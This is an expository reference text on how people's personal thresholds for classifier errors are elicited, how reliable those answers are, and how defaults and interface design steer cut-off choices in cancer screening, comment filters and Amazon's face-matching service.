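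An error tradeoff involves only two outcomes, so eliciting it should take fewer questions. But dropouts from the heart study quit after about eight comparisons on average, and Ana's search took 20. A patient worried about an operation might also be willing to answer more questions than someone setting up a comment filter.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether people could simply explain their reasoning. Thirteen participants wrote explanations for some of their choices. Language models given these explanations and the participants' earlier answers predicted at most 79% of the later choices, compared with 82% for the weights alone. The explanations brought no visible gain, though with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

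### Learning from behaviour

Another approach is to infer people's thresholds from their decisions. *An online international comparison of thresholds for triggering a negative response* (White, Oostendorp and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to do this with 600 family doctors in six European countries. Each doctor would read 20 descriptions of imaginary patients, estimate each patient's chance of dying within a year, and say whether that death would surprise them. Doctors use this question to identify people who may need palliative care.

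The researchers defined a doctor's threshold as the probability above which no death would surprise the doctor. They measured uncertainty as the gap between that threshold and the lowest probability at which a death would not be a surprise. In one of their examples, a doctor would be surprised by every death below 60% and by none above it, so the uncertainty is zero. In another, a doctor would not be surprised by one death at 10% but would be surprised by others up to 95%, so the threshold is 95% and the uncertainty is 85 percentage points.

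These are thresholds for surprise, but the same method could find a threshold for action. Ana could read 20 cases and say whether she would want the operation in each. The method's main weakness is that one careless answer at a high probability can determine the result. It would be safer to fit a curve to all 20 answers and take the probability at which she is equally likely to say yes or no.

Comment filters can learn a user's thresholds from real decisions rather than hypothetical ones. Gajewska and colleagues designed a filter that starts each new user at the population median for each of its ten thresholds. These thresholds are cut-offs on severity scores rather than on probabilities, so the filter can learn them without calibrated scores, but they wouldn't carry over to another classifier.

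When the user flags a comment whose severity s is below the current threshold, the filter lowers the threshold:

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × s

The same formula raises the threshold when the user leaves a comment unflagged and s is more than 0.1 above the threshold. The learning rate α starts at about 0.3, falls steadily to 0.1 over the first 100 comments, and then stays there.

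Suppose a new user's threshold for insults is 0.50. If she flags a comment with a severity of 0.30, the threshold drops to 0.44. If she then sees a comment with a severity of 0.60 and doesn't flag it, the threshold rises to 0.49. After 100 comments, flagging a comment with a severity of 0.30 would lower a threshold of 0.50 only to 0.48.

Because α never falls below 0.1, the threshold never fully settles. After about seven more changes, what the filter had learned before them accounts for less than half of the threshold's value. This helps when a user's preferences change, but a few careless flags can noticeably shift the threshold even after years of use. The researchers tested learning on at most 22 ratings per person, so they don't yet know how the filter behaves in the long run.

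One flag can also change thresholds unrelated to the user's complaint. If she flags an insult that contains no violence, the filter also lowers her violence threshold, because the comment's violence score is below it. If she flags many insults, she could end up with a filter that is also stricter about violence. Asking why she flagged a comment would avoid this but make flagging more work.

A more cautious way to combine a user's own answers with the population's is to take a weighted average:

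setting = k × own estimate + (1 − k) × population value

The weight k on a person's own answers is n/(n + m), where n is the number of answers so far and m is the number at which those answers and the population value count equally. Suppose the population value is 20%, Ana's answers alone give 10%, and m is 5. Her estimated threshold starts at 20% and falls to 15% after five answers and 12% after 20. A designer should choose a larger m if individual answers are unreliable or if people differ little from one another, because the population value then remains the better guide for longer.

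Any method that learns from flags needs a rule for unflagged comments. Gajewska and colleagues treat them as acceptable, but a reader may have scrolled past a comment or not bothered to report it. The filter also limits the evidence available, since a user can't show that she would tolerate a comment she never sees. Her threshold rises only when she leaves a comment well above it unflagged, but the filter usually hides those comments, so her threshold could fall easily and rarely recover. Showing her a small random sample of hidden comments would provide the missing evidence, though she would have to agree to see comments she might find offensive.

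## How reliable are the thresholds people give?

Every elicitation method produces a number, even when the person is guessing. A clinic that stores Ana's threshold as 10% should know whether she would give the same answer next month, or to a differently worded question. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about cancer screening, where answers vary widely with the form of the question. Simple algebra shows when a noisy answer is still worth using.

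### One threshold from 1,018 people

The choice experiment by Dennison and colleagues shows how much uncertainty a single threshold can hide. They recruited 1,018 UK adults, 414 mainly through a network of people interested in healthcare (sample A) and 604 through Prolific, a paid survey platform (sample B). Each person answered nine questions about an unnamed cancer, choosing each time between two screening programmes and no screening. Each question gave the lifetime results for 1,000 people, including overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating a real cancer that would never have made the person ill.

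| Result per 1,000 people | Range for screening | Coefficient, sample A | Coefficient, sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 3–10 | −0.294 | −0.270 |
| Cancers diagnosed | 44–50 | −0.070 | −0.025 up to 48, −0.214 above |
| Overdiagnoses | 2–30 | −0.012 | −0.006 |
| False positives | 200–500 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| False negatives | 1–50 | −0.022 | −0.022 |

Each coefficient is the change in a programme's appeal from one more case per 1,000 people. Dividing 0.022 by 0.002 gives 11, so one false negative does as much harm as 11 false positives, which corresponds to a threshold of about 8%.

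Rounding alone makes this figure uncertain. A coefficient reported as 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025, so the harm ratio could be from 8.6 to 15 and the threshold from about 10% down to 6%. The paper also reports the percentage that each result contributed to people's choices, and working backwards from those percentages gives thresholds of 9.6% for sample A and 7.5% for sample B.

These thresholds are probably too high because they exclude deaths, which the experiment counted separately. By the same calculation, participants would accept about 130 to 155 false positives to prevent one death. If one missed case in ten led to a death that screening would have prevented, including those deaths would lower the threshold to about 4%.

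The averages also hide large differences between people. Dennison and colleagues sorted each sample into three classes. About two-thirds of participants fell into a class that cared mainly about preventing deaths and strongly preferred screening. According to the model, people in this class would probably choose screening even if it caused harm and prevented no cancers or deaths (a probability of at least 76% in sample B and 92% in sample A). About a quarter of participants traded benefits against harms, and would probably accept a programme with results like those of bowel cancer screening. The remaining 8% to 10% showed no clear pattern.

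People who would accept screening that only does harm may not be weighing the errors at all, or they may want something the experiment left out, such as reassurance. *Enthusiasm for cancer screening in Great Britain* (Waller, Osborne and Wardle, 2014) found that 49% of 2,024 people aged 50 to 80 would take a test for an untreatable cancer. But people can want screening and still care where the cut-off is set. For example, a woman who would never refuse a mammogram may prefer one with fewer false alarms.

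It is also unclear how well participants understood the questions. The first version of the survey included three true-or-false comprehension questions, but the researchers removed them after 259 responses because people found them intimidating and dropped out. 80% of sample A and 63% of sample B found the task difficult. Only about half of all participants said they had taken false positives into account, and ignoring them pulls the estimated threshold towards zero.

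The model also underestimated real attendance. It predicted that between 9% and 50% of people would attend a programme like breast screening, but about 70% of those invited in England do. This is a reason not to treat the weights as precise, though it doesn't prove them wrong, because real decisions depend on much more than error counts.

### Different questions, different thresholds

*Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* reports a similar experiment that gave a very different threshold. To avoid one death, 250 women in England and Wales would accept either 205 more false positives or 2.59 more false negatives. That implies that they considered a false negative about 79 times as harmful as a false positive, which gives a threshold of 1.2%.

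A missed ovarian cancer may well seem worse than a missed case of an unnamed cancer. But women in the ovarian survey were also told that about 3% of false positives would lead to unnecessary surgery, which should have raised the threshold.

The range of numbers on the screen may also explain the difference. In the ovarian survey, the maximums were 4,000 false positives and 20 false negatives per 10,000 people, a ratio of 200 to 1. In Dennison and colleagues' survey, they were 500 and 50 per 1,000, a ratio of 10 to 1. Someone who treated the maximum of each error as equally bad would have a harm ratio of 200 in the first survey and 10 in the second. The actual results, 79 and 11, differ in the same direction. If the ranges influenced people's answers, the researchers partly determined the threshold when they chose those ranges.

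Surveys also differ on how many false positives are worth accepting to prevent one death. The ovarian study compares its figure with those from *Women's benefits and harms trade-offs in breast cancer screening* (Sicsic, Pelletier-Fleury and Moumjid, 2018) and an older American survey that asked women directly what they thought reasonable.

| Who answered | Cancer | False positives accepted per death avoided |
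|---|---|---|
| French women | Breast | 48 |
| UK adults | Unnamed | About 130–155 |
| Women in England and Wales | Ovarian | 205 |
| American women | Breast | 500 or more for 63% of them, 10,000 or more for 37% |

The choice experiments in the first three rows give lower figures than the direct question in the last row. The difference could come from the method, the country or the decade, and no study in the table asked the same people both kinds of question.

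The answer scale can have an even larger effect. In *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 people in the UK how many cases of overdetection (overdiagnosis) they would accept per 1,000 people screened, and allowed any answer up to 1,000. When screening prevented one death, the median answer was between 112 and 150, depending on the cancer. An earlier survey, which offered only seven answers, most of them low and none above 100 per 1,000 people, had found a median of one case per life saved.

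The survey also varied the number of deaths that screening prevented. For breast cancer, women accepted a median of 150 overdetected cases when screening prevented one death and 314 when it prevented five. The number of cases accepted per death prevented fell from 150 to 63, whereas a fixed rate of exchange would have kept it constant. This suggests that many people had a rough sense of "a lot" or "a few" and adjusted it a little. Between 7% and 14% would accept overdetection in all 1,000 people, although they had read in the survey that only 5% would get cancer.

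Percentages may cause similar trouble. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013), the study of CT scans for bowel cancer, also covered polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The median participant, across patients and professionals, would give up 45 percentage points of specificity for a 10-point gain in sensitivity to cancer, and 15 points for the same gain in sensitivity to polyps.

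These answers differ only threefold as percentages, but because polyps are 125 times as common as cancers, they work out to 2,250 false alarms per extra cancer detected and 6 per extra polyp. The answers could mean that people consider a cancer hundreds of times as serious as a polyp, or that they looked only at the percentages and ignored the counts beside them.

Some participants changed their minds within minutes. In the cancer questions, 47 people accepted the lowest specificity offered, at which 90% of healthy people would get a false alarm. The software then reminded them of the possible harms, and 16 (34%) decided that this was too many.

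### Asking the same person twice

Two methods can also give conflicting results for the same people. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016) surveyed 3,469 people in doctors' waiting rooms in England to find the lowest risk at which patients would want a cancer test. Each person read about symptoms that carried a 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% risk of cancer and said whether they would want a test. At a risk of 1%, 87% wanted one, compared with 89% at a risk of 10%. Most people either had a threshold below 1% or did not base their choice on the stated risk.

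The researchers also asked those who said yes how much they would pay, hoping that the amounts would rise with the risk. For a chest X-ray, the average amount rose from £305 at a 1% risk to £365 at 10%, but the share of people who wanted the X-ray stayed at 92%. For a colonoscopy, the share rose from 81% to 89%, but the average amount fell slightly. Either measure alone would have misled the researchers about which test people wanted more as their risk increased.

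Two weeks later, 47 of 48 volunteers gave the same yes-or-no answer as before, but only 14 of 42 gave the same amount of money. Most people say yes to any cancer test, so about 79% of the yes-or-no pairs would have matched even if everyone had answered at random with an 88% chance of saying yes. The actual answers were more stable than that, but they show only that people's thresholds stayed on the same side of the risk in the question. A threshold could have moved from 0.9% to 0.1% without changing any answer.

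Choice experiments often repeat a question within the same survey. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australian women to choose between ways of using AI in screening, and 74% made the same choice when a question was repeated. Since there were only two options, we would expect this result if about half the women had firm views and the rest chose at random. The researchers described the AI's accuracy by comparison with radiologists, partly because they thought sensitivity and specificity would be too demanding.

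People's answers seem to be less consistent over longer gaps. *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* estimated each patient's priorities for pain treatment from a set of choices, then did so again three months later. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.37. Some patients' priorities may have changed as they gained experience of treatment, and the study can't separate such changes from noise.

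The standard gamble did better in *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, where 21 people in Lebanon each valued eight health states and repeated the task three to four weeks later. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.67. But much of that probably comes from everyone rating mild illness above severe illness both times, so it is weak evidence about whether one person differs reliably from another. A threshold is also less stable than the utilities behind it, as Ana's standard gamble showed.

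### Understanding, numeracy and past false alarms

Misunderstanding the errors being traded could distort people's thresholds more than poor arithmetic does. For *Women's Acceptance of Overdetection in Breast Cancer Screening*, Stiggelbout, Copp and colleagues (2020) surveyed 803 women in Australia and the Netherlands. About half would always choose screening, even if it overdetected six cancers for each death it prevented. But only 33% picked the correct description of overdetection afterwards, although the survey had explained how it differs from a false positive. The others chose the description of a false positive or said they didn't know.

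Women who understood overdetection better accepted less of it, but scores on a short numeracy test made no difference. In the ovarian cancer experiment, numerical ability was also unrelated to how often women refused screening. Numeracy may still affect the threshold itself, because a woman can accept screening and still misjudge the difference between 20 and 200 false alarms.

Stiggelbout and colleagues showed each woman four scenarios with different treatments, in random order. Acceptance tended to be highest for the scenario shown first, though the trend was weak, and they interpret this as learning. If they are right, a patient who answers only one question gives a less considered answer than she would after answering several.

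In this survey, women who had had a biopsy or a callback for further tests after screening accepted as much overdetection as the others, which suggests that a false alarm may not change someone's view of false alarms. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for a Canadian task force, reports the same result, but from the same survey.

This is weak evidence about thresholds. Overdetection is a different harm from a false positive, and because of a programming error, the answers about being called back were usable only for the Australian women. The survey also compared different women at one time. A better study would ask people for their threshold before screening and again after some of them had received a false alarm.

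### Does the threshold exist before the question?

Another view is that people often construct their preferences while answering, so there may be no existing threshold, such as 10% for Ana, for the survey to mismeasure. Few patients have ever compared false alarms with missed cancers, so they make up an answer from what is in front of them, including the range of the numbers, the order of the questions and any hints about what a sensible person would say.

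*Guidance or Misdirection?* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026) reviews evidence that fits this view. Practice questions, extra time and reminders can change the weights people appear to give to different outcomes, even when researchers add them only to improve data quality.

Their own experiment involved 626 patients with heart failure. In one training question, patients could choose either of two implanted devices, both of which had risks and no benefits, or no device. More than half (340) chose a device. The researchers told a random half of these 340 that the device would not improve their daily activities and could kill them or cause complications, then let them choose again. Of the 170 who got this message, 71% still chose a device.

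The message also affected answers to later questions, in which the devices did have benefits. Patients who had seen it chose "no device" more often, and their choices became 25% less consistent. The message may have corrected a misunderstanding, or patients may have taken it as a hint that devices were the wrong answer. Because a single sentence changed their answers, it is hard to say which set of answers shows what the patients wanted.

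People seem more likely to have imprecise preferences than none at all. Ana may be sure that she would want surgery at a 40% risk of cancer and refuse it at 1%, but have no definite view between 5% and 15%. The wording of the question then affects which threshold in that range she gives. This variation is harmless because she would accept any setting in the range, but it becomes a problem if the wording moves her answer outside it.

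### When a noisy answer still helps

Suppose that each person does have a true threshold, t, and that elicitation measures it with some error. It is then possible to work out how large the error can be before a shared setting becomes the better choice. (The calculation is this reference's own.)

If, as before, scores are calibrated and evenly spread, and harms add up to the same total for everyone, the loss from a wrong cut-off grows with the square of its distance from t. We then need only the average squared distance to compare the options.

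Let the shared setting be the average of everyone's true thresholds, and let σ² be the variance of those thresholds around it. With the shared setting, the average squared distance is σ². With personal settings, each cut-off equals t plus an error. If the errors average zero and have variance τ², the average squared distance is τ². Personal settings therefore do better on average only if

τ² < σ²

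In other words, people must differ from each other by more than their answers differ from the truth.

A system can also take a weighted average, like the one described for learning from behaviour, with weight w on the person's answer and 1 − w on the population average. If the errors are unrelated to the true thresholds, the average squared distance is

w²τ² + (1 − w)²σ²

This is smallest when

w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

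and its value is then σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²), which is always less than both σ² and τ². Even an answer too noisy to use by itself improves on the shared setting when it gets the right weight.

For example, suppose true thresholds average 20% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the error in one answer has a standard deviation of 10 points. Then σ² is 64, τ² is 100 and the best weight is 64/164, or 0.39. The last column of the table assumes that 7 people per 1,000 fall within each percentage point of the score and that the two harms add up to 50 points of utility, as they do for Ana and Ruth.

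| Setting | Average squared distance | Loss per 100 people tested, in points of utility |
|---|---|---|
| Shared setting of 20% | 64 | 11.2 |
| One answer, used as given | 100 | 17.5 |
| One answer, weighted | 39 | 6.8 |
| Average of two answers, used as given | 50 | 8.8 |
| Average of two answers, weighted | 28 | 4.9 |

On average, people are worse off when the classifier uses their single answers directly than when it ignores those answers and uses the shared setting. If Ana's true threshold is 10% and she says 4%, the weighted rule gives her 13.8%, which is closer to her true threshold than either her answer or the shared setting. Asking twice and averaging the answers halves τ² if their errors are independent, which is enough for personal settings to do better than the shared one without any weighting.

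All these losses are small compared with the value of the test, which is about 305 points per 100 people for someone like Ana and 125 for someone like Ruth.

A designer can estimate the weight by asking a group of people the same question twice. If their true thresholds stay the same and the errors are independent, the correlation between the two rounds equals σ²/(σ² + τ²). This correlation is the best weight for a single answer, and personal settings break even with a shared one when it is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.37, like the one in the pain study, personal settings would do worse than a shared one unless the system weights them.

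A single survey can't replace this test, because the variation in its answers includes both real differences between people and errors. In the example, the answers would have a variance of 164, although the true thresholds have a variance of only 64. A designer who treated all of that variation as real would greatly overestimate the gain from personal settings. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments and found that researchers rarely examined whether some people's answers were noisier than others'.

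The assumption most likely to fail is that errors average zero. If the wording pushes everyone's answer up by 6 points, the average squared distance for personal settings rises by 36. Asking the same question again won't correct or reveal this bias, since people may give the same distorted answer both times. Errors also can't average zero for someone whose true threshold is close to zero, because no answer can be negative. This is a serious limitation in cancer screening, where many thresholds seem to be around 1%. Using the logarithm of the harm ratio might suit these users better, but the loss would no longer follow the simple squared rule.

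### The developer is guessing too

Defenders of personal settings can object that the comparison unfairly assumes the developer knows the average threshold, which most developers have never measured. The sleep-scoring researchers guessed, and most of their scorers wanted a different threshold. Using a standard accuracy measure doesn't avoid guessing, because those measures also weight the errors.

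The reply is a strong one. If the shared setting is d points away from the average of people's true thresholds, its average squared distance from those thresholds rises from σ² to σ² + d². In the example, a developer who chose 14% or 26% instead of 20% would lose the whole advantage over using each person's single answer unweighted.

But the same reasoning supports using people's answers to set one better cut-off for everyone. Random errors that spoil individual answers largely cancel in an average. With 100 people, the average answer in the example would have a standard error of only 1.3 points. The clinic could therefore set a shared cut-off quite well from a survey too noisy to set Ana's own, as long as the question didn't push everyone in the same direction.

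### What improves the answers?

Many surveys use icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols coloured to show how many people have each outcome. They also tend to use natural frequencies, such as 9 people in 1,000, instead of percentages. Dennison and colleagues used both because guidance on communicating risk recommends them. But all their participants saw the same format, so the experiment can't show whether that format made the thresholds more reliable. Stiggelbout and colleagues also used pictures and counts, and two-thirds of the women still couldn't identify overdetection.

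The ovarian cancer researchers showed 50 women four ways of presenting the risks. Most preferred a probability tree, which splits a group of people into branches and gives the number on each. This shows which format the women found easiest to read, which may not be the one that gives the most stable answers.

The evidence for fuller explanations is better. The ASCO Post describes a randomised trial by Hersch and colleagues in which 879 Australian women received a decision aid about breast screening, with or without information on overdetection. Women who got the information were more likely to make an informed choice and less keen to be screened. The trial didn't measure thresholds, but its results suggest that a woman's threshold may change once she learns about overdetection.

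Extra time is less clearly an improvement. Genie and colleagues cite a study in which people given longer to think chose more consistently but also weighted the outcomes differently. The form of the question also affects reliability. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, people who picked the best and worst items from short lists gave more repeatable answers than people who ranked them. The items were life values such as security, so the result may not apply to medical errors.

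Asking the question twice has the clearest mathematical justification, but only if the person doesn't remember the first answer or repeat the same mistake. When Ana books a test, the clinic could ask how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed case, then have her compare two versions of the test on the day. If her two answers implied thresholds of 4% and 30%, a nurse could show her the error counts at both and ask which she meant.

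## How can defaults and interfaces steer the choice?

Many people who could choose their own cut-off never will, so the system applies its default. The rest choose on a screen where someone else has set the range, the labels and often a starting value. A provider can therefore shift the operating point substantially while still letting everyone choose.

### When most people leave the setting alone

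Suppose 1,000 people take the test in the running example. Of these, 800 keep the default and 200 choose for themselves, and both groups are equally likely to be ill. The table shows the errors if all 200 choose the same cut-off.

| Default | Cut-off the other 200 choose | Ill people missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 200 |
| 10% | 30% | 14 | 176 |
| 30% | 10% | 26 | 104 |
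| 30% | 30% | 30 | 80 |

If the provider raises the default from 10% to 30%, the test misses 16 more ill people. If the 200 active choosers all make the same change, it misses only four more. The default matters less when the interface allows extreme settings. If the 200 all chose to be flagged, they would receive 180 false alarms, more than the 160 among the 800 people at the 10% default.

The default also affects the value of the test. Suppose half the patients are like Ana and half like Ruth, and a random 20% pick their own best setting. The test is worth an average of 1.71 points of utility with a default of 10% and 2.03 with a default of 30%. Even if everyone who moved away from the 10% default were like Ruth, who gains most by moving, the average would reach only 1.82. The clinic would do better than this by giving everyone 30% with no choice, which yields 2.00.

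### Why people keep a default

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when they had to opt in, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The default therefore determined the choice for about 40% of participants, and many people who did not opt in would apparently have agreed to donate if asked.

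Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, discuss three explanations for why people keep defaults. People may take the default as a recommendation, find it easier to keep, or treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching. All three could easily apply to a classifier's cut-off. For example, a user who doesn't know what a cut-off of 0.8 does has some reason to assume that an expert picked it.

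People leave a setting alone both when they don't much mind and when they don't understand it. Usage figures would look the same in both cases, but the consequences differ. If Ana has no firm view between 5% and 15%, she loses almost nothing by keeping a default of 12%. With a default of 30% labeled "standard sensitivity", she loses 6.7 true positives per 1,000 people and may never find out.

Time pressure may also matter. Across four experiments and a pooled analysis that added four pilots, *The Limits of Defaults* found that defaults favouring the desired action had a bigger advantage when people had little time, and little or none when they had longer. But the evidence on quick and careful thinking is mixed. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that people's susceptibility to such influences depended on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether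 they decided automatically or deliberately.

### How strong are default effects?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

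The results varied widely, and almost none of the variation was due to sampling error. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found that the default significantly increased uptake, ten found no significant effect, and two found that it reduced uptake. Defaults worked better for purchases and worse for environmental choices. The researchers suggest this may be because people hold consumer preferences less strongly. The 27-point effect was also measured on opt-in and opt-out choices, so it doesn't carry over directly to a slider with 100 positions.

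Journals may publish successes more readily than failures, but Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that this had inflated their average. One test suggested that eight studies with larger-than-average effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. Another test showed no bias, but it is unreliable when studies differ this much.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect for defaults, 0.62. It covered more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. The average effect for all nudges was 0.43 after a correction to the data, and the results showed signs of publication bias.

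Researchers dispute how much this bias matters. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, adjusted the same data and got an overall average effect of 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, their estimate was 0.12, with a range of uncertainty from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, that estimate rose to 0.23, and the data favoured some effect over none by about three to one. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got overall averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their pessimism, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues.

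Some nudges can have large effects even if the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that two of the corrections assume a bell curve of true effects, which implies that almost as many nudges backfire as succeed. Yet 91% of the observed effects were positive. Many small positive effects and a few large ones could produce the same data with much less bias. Even under the two corrected models, the positive true effects average 0.26 and 0.44.

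Defaults very probably influence choices on average, though by less than the uncorrected estimates of 0.6 or 0.7. Because the effects vary so much, a provider that wants to know what its own default does must measure it.

### The default in Amazon's face-matching service

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face-matching service that Amazon was selling to police forces. The ACLU kept Amazon's default match settings and compared photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested (Snow 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

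Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) wrote that the default of 80% suited many general uses but that police should use at least 99%. But Amazon's advice had been inconsistent. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a company spokesperson recommending 95% or higher for police. According to POGO's *About Face*, an earlier Amazon post had used 85% in an example about identifying persons of interest.

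Amazon also repeated the test on a collection of faces 30 times as large, and reported that the rate of false matches fell to zero. Both results can be right, because the ACLU used the default settings and Amazon used the ones it recommends. But a police force couldn't judge the tradeoff from Amazon's figure alone, because it doesn't measure how many genuine matches a 99% cut-off would miss. The word "confidence" can also mislead, since many people would read 80% confidence as a four in five chance of being right, yet all 28 false matches scored at least that high.

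Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year in June 2020, and in 2021 extended the suspension until further notice. Amazon Web Services, the division that sells Rekognition, recommends a match threshold of 99% where accuracy matters but leaves the decision to the customer. In August 2026, the default was still 80%, according to its *SearchFacesByImage* documentation page.

### Steering without a default

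The range of a control limits what users can choose. Amazon Web Services' *FaceSearchSettings*, which covers face searches in streaming video, accepts any value from 0 to 100 but treats anything below 80 as 80. This protects people from very loose searches. But a medical slider with a similar minimum, such as 5%, would not let patients whose threshold is 2% choose that value.

The spacing of a slider's steps also affects the choice. Suppose two sliders both run from a threshold of 1% to one of 50%. If each step on the first changes the threshold by the same amount, its midpoint is 25.5%, where a missed case counts as much as 2.9 false alarms. If each step on the second changes that ratio by the same factor, its midpoint is 9.1%, where a missed case counts as much as about ten false alarms. An undecided user who leaves the slider in the middle gets a very different tradeoff depending on the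 spacing.

A label such as "recommended" probably strengthens a default by making it look like advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders judge how strongly each default seemed to imply a recommendation, and found larger effects where it did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the coders were guessing at participants' thoughts. A provider could also influence the choice by deciding when to ask. A patient who has to set her cut-off at the reception desk, with a queue behind her, will probably accept the setting already on the screen.

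Updates that restore the default setting could gradually undo users' choices. If 20% of users pick their own setting, and half of those who lose it choose again after each update, only 2.5% will still have a personal setting after three updates.

These last examples are possibilities rather than documented abuses of a classifier's cut-off. A changed model behind an unchanged setting is better documented, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective without telling anyone. Suppose an update to Ana's test divides everyone's odds of illness by 3.86 and leaves the ranking as it was. Someone who used to score 30% now scores 10%. Ana's saved setting still reads 10%, but it now works as 30% did before:

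| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's setting | 10% | 10% |
| People flagged per 1,000 | 290 | 150 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 200 | 80 |

The provider would have to lower Ana's setting to 2.8% to restore her old operating point. Whether it should depends on which version was calibrated. If the old scores were right, the provider should either correct the new scores or lower the setting. If the old scores were too high and the update fixed them, 10% now gives Ana what she originally asked for, and lowering it would preserve the old error.

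A reader who set a comment filter by trial and error didn't choose her setting as a probability, so she would presumably want the filter to keep hiding about as much as before. A provider that stores only the number can't distinguish her from a user who did choose a probability.

### Who gains from each error?

In the running example, a clinic that lowers the cut-off from 30% to 10% flags 140 more people per 1,000 tested. If it earned £300 for each follow-up scan, it would take in another £42,000. An insurer that paid for those scans would have a reason to keep the cut-off high. A developer who fears being sued over a missed cancer may prefer a low cut-off, because a needless scan is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. A social network might keep its filter loose if heated comments hold people's attention, or tighten it if advertisers complain.

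A default that benefits whoever set it may still be a good one, and the incentive doesn't prove misconduct. Ana would happily accept the clinic's 10%, but Ruth would not, and she can't tell from the number alone whether the clinic was being careful or looking for revenue.

Commercial interests have influenced medical alerts in at least one documented case. In 2020, Practice Fusion, a US supplier of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer and let the manufacturer influence the design of an alert that prompted doctors to consider pain treatment. The alert was rule-based, but the same kind of payment could buy a lower threshold in a classifier, which would be much harder to spot.

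### What the law covers

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It allows the European Commission to issue guidance on specific practices, including giving some options more prominence and repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice. A social network that kept pressing users to loosen a comment filter could well fall under this ban.

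Article 25 doesn't require a platform to offer a cut-off or to pick a good default. It exempts small companies and practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. The article applies only to online platforms, so it doesn't cover a hospital's diagnostic software or a police force's matching system. And because it protects the people who use a service, it would do little for someone whose photograph a police search wrongly returns. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for a breach of Article 25, but that breach concerned the blue checkmark that users could buy.

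In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mainly uses a general ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices and a law about online subscriptions. Its best-known cases are about money. Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over button layouts that led Fortnite players into unwanted purchases, and Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in 2025 over how it enrolled people in Prime and made cancelling difficult.

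The FTC could plausibly act against a provider that falsely claimed its slider would reduce false alarms. A default that is accurately described but merely suits the provider would be a much harder case. The FTC Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices doesn't cover most non-profit organisations, and many American hospitals are non-profit. The Practice Fusion case rested largely on laws against kickbacks.

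### Do the remedies work?

A provider can avoid a default by leaving the box empty and requiring everyone to choose. In the organ donation experiment, this produced almost the same result as making donation the default. But that question was easy to understand. Using noisy answers unadjusted can give worse results than a good shared setting, so requiring a number from people who don't have one in mind could make them worse off. An "I don't know" button would help, but the system would then need a default for everyone who presses it.

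Presets require less of the user and lose surprisingly little. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 5% to 40%, the range of cut-offs that clinicians found reasonable for ADNEX, and that loss grows with the square of the gap. One setting in the middle leaves an average squared distance of 35²/12, or 102. With k presets, each serving an equal part of the range, the distance is

(35/k)²/12

Three presets bring it down to about 11, removing eight-ninths of the loss, if everyone picks the nearest one. This supports Kraft and colleagues' suggestion of a few vetted presets for sleep scorers. But the provider still decides which three to offer, and an unsure user may just take the middle one.

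An interface could also show a default's harm ratio, such as "This setting treats one missed cancer as being as bad as nine needless biopsies." Research on disclosure gives little reason to expect this to make people abandon the default. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 comparisons of nudges with and without an explanatory message, 88% of which involved defaults. The messages didn't weaken the nudges' effect on behaviour and may have strengthened it.

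All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, and the strengthening disappeared among studies that also had a group without any nudge. A harm ratio might do more than these messages because users would learn what the setting means as well as that someone chose it, but this needs testing. Stating the ratio would let doctors and patient groups challenge the default even if nobody changed their setting.

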